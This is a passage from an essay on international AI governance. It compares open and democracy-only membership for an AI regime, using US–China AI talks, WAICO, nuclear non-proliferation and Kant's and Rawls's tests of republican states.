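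Guey and colleagues compared fifteen bodies and documents, including WAICO. They scored each for its emphasis on several principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO's planned design scored +2, the two UN bodies together scored 0, and Bletchley scored −1. Bodies that admit only states with shared values, such as the G7's AI process, tended to have negative scores. Guey and colleagues concluded that these bodies emphasise rights and safety more, while bodies open to all are more willing to emphasise sovereignty and development.

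This contrast comes partly from their formula, which subtracts safety from development and so treats the two as a trade-off. The UN scores zero because it gives weight to both. The signed WAICO agreement also lists safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes, though most of the planned work is about access. Still, the comparison shows that admitting every state changes what the members discuss. Poorer countries join to get technology, and an organisation that wants to keep them will spend much of its time on providing it.

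Guey and colleagues also made three predictions before the agreement was signed, which have largely come true. WAICO's members are mostly developing countries, the agreement sets no political conditions, and few members belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an older group based on shared democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. WAICO's membership is open, but because the rich democracies have chosen to stay out, it covers only one country that builds frontier AI. CEIAS, a European research institute, describes it as an attempt to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance.

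### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have mainly dealt with each other directly. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

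Talks resumed under Trump in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although it was at most the first with the Trump administration. Bessent had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the day of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

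After the summit, the White House announced in a fact sheet a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose.

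Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there that he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China repeated that AI should always remain under human control.

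The most specific promise came a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which version the leaders accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

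These talks show that a democracy and a one-party state can find dangers they both want to avoid, even while they compete. Bessent insisted in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead. But the talks are limited evidence for an open regime, because two governments made these arrangements privately and other states have no part in them. This is close to the government by "a handful of countries" that Guterres rejected in Shanghai.

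### Whether wide membership makes rules weaker

Critics reply that a regime open to every state will agree on very little. If every member has to consent, the least willing one decides how strict the rules are. Their best example is the UN's attempt to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

A UN human-rights expert called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments took up the subject in Geneva the next year. A group of government experts has met annually since 2017, but Chesterman says it got stuck on definitions, such as what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much human control is "meaningful". On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts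 have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

The talks have moved too slowly for a technology that changes within months. Armies have used increasingly autonomous weapons while the talks continued, notably in Ukraine, and every major army may depend on such weapons before the rules are agreed. Anyone who proposes a universal body as the main protection against dangerous AI has to explain why it would work faster.

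However, a democratic membership test would not have solved the problem in Geneva. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Chesterman observes that the more able states were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they were to accept even voluntary commitments. Powerful states resisted whether or not they were democracies, and a coalition of democracies would still have included the United States. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, finds that the smaller group of states that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention also made trade-offs to reach agreement.

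The states that most resist strict rules on frontier AI may be the ones whose systems are most dangerous. A regime could adopt stricter rules by excluding them, but a ban among ten countries without advanced AI would make nobody safer. Including the states that matter therefore means accepting somewhat weaker rules.

Supporters of open membership also answer that rules that demand little at first can be strengthened later. Chesterman points to human rights, where governments deliberately began with commitments that were wide rather than deep. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding document. Two binding covenants followed in 1966 but took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration, and a delay that long is far too slow for AI. Many governments that joined the covenants still violate them.

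The ozone layer is a more encouraging case. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and in 1990 they decided to phase out the main ones. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, and contrasts it with climate change, where governments still find it hard to act even though scientists largely agree on the problem. Industry could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals at a bearable cost. A government that gives up a more capable AI system has no substitute for it, so AI is more like fossil fuels in this respect.

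Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions usually require a crisis, such as the First World War, which led to the League of Nations. If he is right, a weak universal body may still be worth having, because when an accident frightens governments into acting, they will already have a place to meet, a shared account of the evidence and officials who know each other. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund similarly argues that the American and Chinese governments should build channels with each other before they need them.

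Even Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check each other's compliance, and after that a global alert system. Such a ban would require little of any government, since almost all of them have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. A cap on AI training would be much harder to add later, because each major power would have to give up something it wants and trust its rivals to do the same.

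## Proposals for a democratic core within a wider membership

On the third view of membership, democracies could join an AI regime that is open to every country and also form a closer group inside it. All members would accept a few weak rules, and the democracies would make stricter ones with the states they trust. Democracies may lead the regime, but other states would be members too.

### A republic at the centre

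Kant also imagines his league growing from a core, a single powerful republic that becomes "a centre from which other states can be drawn into the federal union". Doyle reads Kant as saying that states would join only after becoming republics, while Hoesch thinks only the founder must be a republic.

The wording fits Hoesch's reading better, since Doyle has to add a step in which each newcomer reforms before joining. But Hoesch points out that the passage is about how the federation could come about in history, not about its legal principles. It shows that Kant could describe the league's growth without mentioning an entry test, but not whether the league may refuse a state.

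Kant wants a republic at the centre because a republic "by its nature must be inclined to perpetual peace". The founder needs this inclination most because it is powerful and no league yet exists to restrain it, whereas a state that joins later finds other members and a place to settle disputes. This is a good reason for democracies to start an AI regime, but it does not entitle them to a permanent inner circle, because Kant gives the founder no authority over the states that follow.

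States that gather around a powerful republic, as the passage describes, can end up depending on it. Kleingeld notes that Kant took a rosy view of the French conquests during the revolutionary wars. In May 1795, a few months before his essay appeared, France made the new Batavian Republic in the Netherlands pay 100 million guilders and support a French army.

### From a loose league to a closer union

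On Kleingeld's account, Kant expects states to approach a coercive federation in stages. They first join the loose league, which makes it easier to reform their governments. As their cultures develop, they agree more on principles of justice, and they choose to form a state of states only after that. Fichte read *Perpetual Peace* similarly in his 1796 review. Kant never explains how states would know when to form the state of states, and he once told his students that the process would take thousands of years.

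A democratic core would let some states take the later step before the others while remaining in the loose league with them. Kant does not discuss this, but Kleingeld's account is compatible with it, provided the core's members join freely and do not force their terms on anyone else.

She argues that global institutions should gain new powers only through fully democratic processes, which also suggests why the core might admit only democracies. A despot can bind his country to keep the peace, but giving a foreign body lasting authority over his people comes close to handing them over by treaty, which Kant does not allow. A loose agreement to limit AI dangers could therefore include any government, but a body with the power to overrule its members would need members whose citizens can consent to that power. This is a better argument for a democratic core than the claim that democracies naturally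 agree with each other.

### Common rules for the worst dangers

In the simplest design, every state accepts a few rules about catastrophic dangers. These might ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, reserve nuclear launch decisions for humans and require governments to report serious accidents. Democracies would also cooperate with each other on things that need more trust, such as sharing chips, testing each other's models before release and exchanging secret information about attacks.

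*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks even as they compete over chips and supply chains. This supports a short common list. But governments can agree that a danger exists long before they let inspectors in. If the list covers only things that no government wants to do, it is open to Gentz's objection that members would have behaved the same way without it.

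*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the Chinese-led group, objects to rules made by "small cliques" but also proposes that the United Nations organise its discussions into tiers by level of risk. Because these tiers would sort dangers rather than countries, China could accept strict rules on the worst dangers without accepting a lower rank.

States have already built several layers, though nobody planned them as a whole. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes four. The G7 leaders met in June, and all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July. Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures supplies of chips and rare earths, had grown to 24 signatories, and China had its own organisation, WAICO.

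These groups do not yet form a core within a wider regime. The UN meeting produced no common rules for the smaller groups to build on. Pax Silica is also a poor example of a democratic core, because Kazakhstan joined it in June and its purpose is secure supply, not safety.

In the UN consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments will therefore expect technology in return for accepting limits, and a democratic core that keeps the chips for itself would have little to offer the wider membership.

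### Entry by conduct

A regime could instead ask what a state does about AI and ignore how it chooses its government. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
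2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator inspects its companies. A state that lacks the expertise can ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.
3. The organisation checks whether the state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

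The standards might require three kinds of licence. A company would need one to train a model using more than a set amount of computation (Trager and colleagues give 10<sup>24</sup> operations as an example) and another to operate as a developer of such models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third, and could not serve unlicensed developers.

Punishing a rule-breaker usually requires governments to act together, and each is tempted to leave the work to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments changed their laws to stop it. But if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

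Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's safety oversight falls below international standards, the United States can bar that country's airlines. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same international minimum. A democracy and a one-party state can apply the same test of conduct without approving of each other's constitutions, which fits Hoesch's point that international law judges states by their outward actions.

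Such a conduct test would not automatically favour democracies. The United States would fail the version that requires licences, because an executive order of June 2026, which Tanner and colleagues describe, explicitly rules out mandatory licensing and gives the government early access to new models only if companies agree. China already makes companies register public chatbots before release, but these checks are largely about political content, and it would have to change its rules too.

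Trager and colleagues do not fully separate conduct from politics, however. They expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict these sales for other reasons. If China passed every inspection and the United States still refused to sell it chips, China would have good reason to doubt that conduct was the real test. States would still benefit from complying, since the import rules would let certified states sell AI products to each other.

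### A concert of the most capable powers

The third design chooses its inner group by power. Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2021) proposes it for world politics in general. Their model is the Concert of Europe, in which Britain, France, Russia, Prussia and Austria managed their disputes after 1815 despite their different forms of government.

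The new concert would consist of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together account for roughly 70 per cent of the world's economic output and military spending. Each would keep a senior representative at a permanent headquarters. The concert would have no formal rules and make no binding decisions. Its members would look for consensus, then pass proposals to the UN and other bodies to carry out. Four regional organisations, including the African Union, would have permanent delegations but not membership.

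Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) presents a concert of major powers and a club of democracies as rival strategies. For AI they could be complementary, with a concert to prevent disasters and a club to share technology. But an AI concert would need different members from those on Haass and Kupchan's list, which includes Russia but leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips that everyone else needs. Only the United States and China clearly qualify by computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent.

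Stewart Patrick, then a colleague of Haass and Kupchan, replied in *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* (World Politics Review) that their proposal was nostalgic and might create more problems than it solved. The historical record is mixed. Haass and Kupchan credit the original concert with half a century of peace, but Britain and France were fighting Russia in the Crimea by 1854. In 1821, Austrian troops put down a revolution in Naples with Russian and Prussian support, the kind of interference Kant's fifth preliminary article forbids. Haass and Kupchan's version would rule out overthrowing governments by force without international consensus.

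A concert also conflicts with Kant's view of small states. Hoesch thinks Kant saw respect for them as a sign that a power wanted peace. Haass and Kupchan admit that their plan gives up representation for effectiveness and reinforces "hierarchy and inequity". Kupchan has since proposed a network of high-level councils in place of a single one, according to Georgetown SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?* States with no place on a council for security could then sit on the one for AI, but most states would still be left out.

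### The nuclear order

The rules for nuclear technology are the best-known example of a layered regime. The widest layer is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which nearly every state has joined. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and requires them to negotiate about disarmament. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and receive a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. The narrower Nuclear Suppliers Group, now with 48 members, coordinates limits on exports.

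The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it normal for states to renounce nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty was not the only reason, since American protection also persuaded countries such as West Germany and Japan to do without them. Inspectors enabled a state to prove that it had given up its weapons, as South Africa did after joining in 1991.

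The discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War revealed serious gaps in IAEA inspections. The agency then began to use information from national intelligence services. Trager and colleagues describe how it protected the services' sources by limiting access to a few officials and punishing leaks. An AI inspectorate would need similar arrangements, because companies and governments will fear that inspectors could pass on their methods.

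The suppliers' group was meant to stop buyers from looking for the least careful seller. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by agreeing on common conditions for sales.

Each of these layers caused resentment. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers it recognised still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Many developing countries see the suppliers' group as a cartel that denies them the technology the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised. Their complaint grew stronger in 2008, when the United States urged the group to exempt India from its usual conditions and it did so, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

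Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the original bargain. However, unequal tiers of membership do not explain every failure. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, as did those in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute each time, which in 2026 was over Iran. The treaty still stayed in force.

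The nuclear comparison has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the objection that states lack the shared sense of danger about AI that they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. It adds that AI governance may develop into a loose set of overlapping institutions instead of a single system. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, while the leading AI powers are still competing with each other for the technology.

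The nuclear order is also a weaker precedent for a democratic core than its layered membership might suggest. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China later joined it. Both were also among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These inner groups worked because their members had nuclear technology, whether or not they were democracies.

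### Whether the outer members are second-class

Kant writes that "no state has authority over any other state". A closer group of democracies can exist within the wider membership without violating this principle, just as two countries can sign a treaty that others have not signed. The group starts to conflict with the principle when it keeps for itself what it forbids to others, or makes rules that others must follow.

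Kant's distinction between rank by birth and rank that belongs to an office helps to separate unacceptable tiers from acceptable ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close to rank by birth, because a state counts as a nuclear power only if it tested a device before 1967, and nothing it does later can change this. The IAEA's board is closer to rank by office, because it reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the list can change. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, with seats for whichever states lead at the time and others for states without frontier systems. The comparison is imperfect, since technical skill does not make a state fit to govern others, but no state would be permanently shut out.

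Equal treatment would be harder to secure in inspections than in voting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five nuclear powers decide which of their sites to offer. If an AI core copied this arrangement by demanding access to Chinese or Brazilian data centres while closing its own, the states outside the core would be second-class members even if every state had an equal vote.

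A small group of states could start the regime and invite the rest later. Trager and colleagues think the prospect of being left out may make a wider agreement easier to reach, but it also puts pressure on states to join. A poor country that would lose its markets by refusing has little real choice, although this pressure is not force in Kant's sense. Such a country needs a part in setting the standards before they take effect. Trager and colleagues propose that experts and representatives from states with and without frontier AI run the negotiations, with input from every UN member. The core could then still start the regime without deciding everything alone.

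### Chips and models that serve both layers

A layered regime depends on states being able to share some things widely and keep others within the core. With nuclear technology this is difficult but possible. Most power reactors use uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, and inspectors can measure how much material a plant holds. Even so, India's test showed that a peaceful reactor could serve a weapons programme.

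AI chips are harder to separate into civilian and military uses. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines and one that plans cyberattacks, and a single model may do both. If the core shares chips for civilian research, it also strengthens its members' armed forces. If it sells chips to outer members for their hospitals, those members could use them to train the systems that the common rules restrict. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, states outside both layers can use it too.

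Governments already control the export of some goods with many uses. Trager and colleagues give the example of common chemicals and laboratory equipment that could help make weapons. The exporting states tell each other which sales they have refused and agree not to supply the same buyer. The same arrangement can keep chips from a suspicious customer, but it does not show what an approved customer does with them. To find out, inspectors would have to check which models a data centre is training, and the regime would have to separate its layers by use rather than by equipment.

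The common rules would then also have to cover military computing. Trager and colleagues leave it out because they expect arms control to be slower and harder than civilian regulation. A certification scheme for companies can start without covering military computing, but a worldwide cap on training could not. If the democratic core kept classified data centres closed to inspectors, China could not know whether the United States was obeying the cap, and the United States would have the same problem with China's classified data centres.

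## Whether China or the United States counts as republican

A regime that reserves membership, or even just a place in its inner core, for republics needs a test of what a republic is and someone to apply it. Supporters of such a rule usually assume that China would fail and the United States would pass. China does fail, more because of how its leaders govern than because of what its constitution says. Whether the United States would pass has become much less certain since 2025.

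### China by Kant's criteria

Kant requires a republic to be representative, and China presents its legislature as representative. The 1982 constitution makes the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power. Citizens can vote from the age of eighteen, but they directly elect only the township and county congresses. Lower congresses elect the deputies to those above the county level, up to the roughly 3,000 in the National People's Congress. Kant could hardly object to indirect elections, since he would have let far fewer people vote. But the Communist Party controls who can stand, and nobody can vote it out. In March 2023 the national deputies gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

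A defender of China could reply that Kant did not demand elections at once, and that China's leaders, like Frederick II, could govern in the spirit of a republic. China's rapid growth has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and most of them would presumably have agreed to that. But Kant thought that a ruler needs public criticism to find out what his people would accept. In *Theory and Practice* he calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. He also praised Frederick for letting his subjects argue as much as they liked, provided they obeyed, whereas China's censors do not let people argue this freely.

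China's constitution gives lawmaking to the National People's Congress and administration to the State Council, which answers to the congress. That alone would not make China a despotism in Kant's sense, since the British cabinet also answers to parliament, but the Communist Party directs both Chinese bodies. Manik Suri, in *Conceptualizing China Within the Kantian Peace*, finds that the executive holds the real power and notes that some scholars call China an "administrative state" instead of a socialist republic. The full congress meets for a week or two each year and has never voted down a government bill.

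Under China's constitution, citizens are equal before the law (Article 33) and no organisation is above it (Article 5). Courts have jailed very senior Party members, including the former security chief Zhou Yongkang, who received a life sentence in 2015. But Party investigators deal with such cases first and decide which ones reach a court. The Party therefore chooses when the law applies to its own leaders, which does not meet Kant's standard of equality.

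The congress also has the constitutional power to decide on war and peace. In practice the army obeys the Party, and Deng Xiaoping and a few other leaders decided to invade Vietnam in 1979. China is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that has not fought a full-scale war since then. This reflects well on its leaders but not on its constitution, since Chinese citizens would have no means of refusing a war.

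### Suri's missing pillar

In 2013, Suri disputed the view that Chinese culture rules out a Kantian peace. The Confucian philosopher Mencius ranked the people above the ruler and argued that they could remove a tyrant, though he did not propose democracy. Chinese scholars have also studied Kant since the reformer Liang Qichao published a series of articles on him in 1903 and 1904, and Li Zehou's book on Kant set off a "Kant Fever" after 1979.

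In *Kant's Treatise on Peace as a Draft for an International Peace Order*, Diehl (2025) doubts that Kant's essay could gain acceptance in China. He thinks Chinese ethics lacks Kant's respect for the individual, and that Chinese scholars are more interested in Hegel. Suri cites a study that found Kant and Hegel were the non-Marxist Western philosophers mentioned most in leading Chinese journals. Taiwan is better evidence against Diehl, because its people share the language and much of the heritage of the mainland and have elected their president directly since 1996.

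Suri then assessed China's conduct against three supports of a Kantian peace, namely international institutions, trade and liberal democracy. China did well on institutions and trade. By early 2010 it had signed 115 bilateral investment treaties, more than any other country. It had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and accepted binding arbitration of trade disputes, although its leaders had long resisted giving up any sovereignty. By Suri's figures, China's trade with the United States grew from $33 billion in 1992 to $539 billion in 2011.

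The "missing pillar" was liberal democracy. In 2009 the authorities arrested Liu Xiaobo, a campaigner for constitutional reform, and a court sentenced him to eleven years in prison for "inciting subversion of state power". Suri thought this lack of democracy explained why China was ambivalent about international law and, for example, refused to take its South China Sea disputes to legal bodies. He concluded that China would have to become more democratic to strengthen its commitment to international law, and that the Chinese themselves had to bring about the change.

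China has since moved further from democracy. In 2018 the congress abolished the two-term limit on the presidency and wrote the Party's leadership into the first article of the constitution. In 2020 it imposed a security law on Hong Kong, where the authorities then jailed many opposition politicians. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden rates democracy using the judgments of more than 4,200 experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places China among the lowest-scoring countries, along with Myanmar and North Korea.

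Suri's link between democracy and respect for international law has held up less well. China's 2016 rejection of an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea fits the link, but the two countries' conduct on trade does not. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and in 2020 China joined the European Union and others in setting up a substitute.

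### Rawls's decent peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a more lenient test in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal peoples should also fully respect "decent hierarchical peoples" as equals, even though these are not democracies. In his view, other peoples need not tolerate outlaw states, which refuse to follow reasonable rules between peoples.

A decent hierarchical people has to meet these conditions:

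1. It has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means.
2. Its laws secure basic human rights for everyone. These include life and subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and the same treatment for similar cases. Judges and officials must sincerely believe that the law serves the common good.
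3. It has a "consultation hierarchy". People need not have an equal vote, but each belongs to a group that the government consults. They may express dissent through these groups, and officials must take it seriously and give a reply.

China's best case on aggression is that it has gone a long time without fighting a full-scale war and has settled its borders by agreement with twelve of its fourteen land neighbours. The case against it is strongest at sea. A 2005 law authorises force to stop Taiwan from becoming formally independent, and Chinese coast guard ships have fired water cannon at Philippine boats. China regards Taiwan as an internal matter, but it would still be threatening a government it has never controlled. Reasonable people could disagree about whether China meets this condition.

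China has provided subsistence, which Rawls counts as part of the right to life, better than many freer countries. But in 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this finding and describes its policy as a response to terrorism. Even if that was the motive, mass detention without trial violates Rawls's human rights condition.

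China may come closer to having a consultation hierarchy, but it does not protect people who question the system itself. A national advisory conference brings together small permitted parties, ethnic minorities, religious bodies and business groups, and hundreds of thousands of people commented on drafts of the 2020 civil code. These procedures can change the details of a law. Rawls, however, expected a government to answer dissent with a serious reply, and Liu was sent to prison for helping write a petition for constitutional reform.

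China therefore does not qualify as decent. Its human rights abuses in Xinjiang also exclude it from Rawls's category of "benevolent absolutism", which covers governments that respect human rights but give their people no real part in decisions. Cavallar would admit Rawls's decent societies to Kant's federation, which would let in some monarchies and one-party states. China, the main focus of the debate about AI, would qualify only if the federation used the much lower standard of excluding only totalitarian regimes.

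### The United States by the same tests

When Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies in October 2024, V-Dem still classed the United States as a liberal democracy. By the end of 2025, the country had lost that status for the first time in over fifty years. According to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026), it fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

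Nord and colleagues find that the decline was very uneven. Legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, to their lowest level in over a century. Freedom of expression and equality before the law fell to their lowest levels in sixty years. Elections remained stable, so V-Dem still counts the United States as an "electoral democracy". The figures end in 2025, so they do not cover the midterm elections of November 2026.

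The United States still easily meets Kant's criterion of representation, since voters can replace both Congress and the president. It does worse on the separation of powers. In 2025 President Trump declared an emergency to impose tariffs on most countries, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. This is close to despotism in Kant's sense. Federal courts ruled that year that the president had exceeded his powers, so the separation had weakened but not disappeared.

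V-Dem's measure is only a rough guide here, because it mainly concerns whether legislators question and investigate the executive. A president could escape such scrutiny and still carry out only the laws that Congress passed. It is also hard to say whether the United States meets the standard of equality before the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Many Americans consider this a breach of the principle that nobody stands above the law, but Kant exempted the head of state from coercion.

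The United States departs furthest from Kant's idea of a republic in how it decides to go to war. *Kant in the Age of Thucydides*, from the US Air Force's Air University, observes that presidents have monopolised decisions on war since Korea, and concludes that neither the United States nor Britain is republican by Kant's standard. "Monopolised" is too strong, because Congress authorised both wars against Iraq and the one in Afghanistan. But Kant required a vote on each war, and Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 without one. Czempiel, whom Cavallar discusses, calls modern Western democracies "collective monarchies" for this reason. A test this strict would exclude almost every state in the proposed coalition.

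Rawls's tests also raise problems for the United States. He says a liberal people has a government that answers to its voters and does not serve large concentrations of private wealth. Diehl reports that critics such as Senator Bernie Sanders already consider the United States a plutocracy. As for aggression, in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, although he said a year later that he would not use it. Denmark is one of the three highest-scoring democracies on V-Dem's index. Doyle's theory would not predict such a threat between liberal states, though no war followed.

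Doyle's reading of Kant would not have predicted the decline of democracy in the United States either. Huntley, who developed that reading, argued that security from attack helps a republic stay free, and that an old liberal democracy was unlikely to change quickly or without public warning. There were public warnings in the United States, but the change was quick, even though the country is the most powerful and secure democracy.

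Kant's preliminary articles suggest one explanation. For decades the United States has kept a large standing army, borrowed to pay for wars and intervened in other countries, and each war gave the president more room to act without Congress. This probably helps explain why the presidency was so powerful by 2025. It explains less about the timing, since American democracy improved greatly after 1965, when the army was larger than it is now and was fighting in Vietnam.

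### When a member stops qualifying

If liberal democracies had formed a coalition in 2024, they would have had to decide within two years what to do about the United States, their strongest member. The coalition would have lost most of its computing power by expelling the United States, but if it had done nothing, Chinese officials could reasonably have called its membership standard a pretext.

The European Union shows how hard it is to act against a member. In 2018 the European Parliament began a procedure against Hungary under which a state that breaches democratic values can lose its voting rights. All the other governments must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent, and Poland's government at the time promised to protect Hungary. At the end of 2025 Hungary was still a full member, and V-Dem still classed it as an electoral autocracy. The Council of Europe expelled Russia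 in 2022 for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, within three weeks of the attack, after keeping it as a member through two decades of movement away from democracy.

Expulsion could also come too soon. Brazil's democracy declined under one government and recovered after 2022, and ten of the eighteen countries that V-Dem considers democratising are recovering from an earlier decline. A coalition would do better to suspend a member's privileges than to end its membership. It could stop sending new chips or secret information to a government that had slipped, though it could not recover chips already delivered, and the government would still be bound by the safety rules. Expelling a powerful state for becoming less democratic would release it from those rules and make everyone else less safe.

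### Different kinds of state, or different degrees

The discussion so far has treated states as either republican or not, a division on which Doyle's separate peace depends. Cavallar, following John MacMillan, argues that states differ "as a matter of degree rather than kind". Kant compares the ideal republic to the invisible church, the idea behind every visible church. A country that calls itself a republic may be moving away from the ideal while a monarchy moves towards it.

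Cavallar points out that Doyle's list of liberal regimes includes France from 1790 to 1795, a period that covers the Terror, when the revolutionary government executed thousands of people. A classification that counts the Terror as liberal is clearly flawed, but that does not make every classification arbitrary. For most countries, it is fairly clear whether voters can remove their government, and in China they cannot. Cavallar's argument matters more for countries where this is less clear.

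V-Dem's own figures illustrate this. Its best estimate is that 87 countries were democracies at the end of 2025, but the possible range runs from 74 to 95, because 21 countries lie too close to the line to be sure. A coalition could draw its line in four places:

| Country | Liberal democracies only (31) | Certain democracies (74) | Best estimate (87) | Possible democracies (95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
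| Japan | in | in | in | in |
| United States | out | in | in | in |
| Kenya | out | out | in | in |
| Mexico | out | out | out | in |
| India | out | out | out | out |
| China | out | out | out | out |

The best estimate puts Kenya and Mexico on opposite sides, but it is uncertain enough that either could belong on the other side. Mexico's government would find it hard to explain to its voters why Kenya could buy advanced chips and Mexico could not.

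India is further from the line, and V-Dem has many reasons for placing it there, including pressure on the press and the opposition. Even so, Indian voters took away the governing party's majority in 2024. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* describes a minimum standard for democracy that requires broad suffrage and relatively free elections that the opposition has a reasonable chance of winning. India has a good claim to meet it. The choice between two respectable definitions would therefore decide whether more than 1.4 billion people lived inside or outside the coalition.

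Graded membership would reduce the damage from misjudging a country, because one that scored slightly lower would lose only some privileges. This works for sharing chips and intelligence, where members can extend trust gradually, but not for a ban on dangerous training, which a state either accepts or doesn't.

### Who would judge

States have no common judge to decide whether their constitutions are republican, just as they have none to settle their disputes. Diehl notes that neither China nor the United States recognises an international court's authority over its conflicts, so a court is unlikely to decide whether either counts as republican. The decision would then fall to the federation's members or some other outside body.

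Governments rarely stick to a definition when they choose their own partners. President Biden invited about 110 governments to his Summit for Democracy in December 2021, including Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, all of which the American organisation Freedom House rated "not free". He did not invite Hungary, which Freedom House rated "partly free".

An independent index would be more consistent, but experts disagree and revise their own work. V-Dem counts the United States as an electoral democracy, while Polity, an older data series, described it in October 2025 as "no longer a democracy", according to *American Democracy Reaches 50-Year Low* (2026). V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years with each new edition. This is good research practice, but it means a government could later be found to have failed the test in a year when it was thought to have passed.

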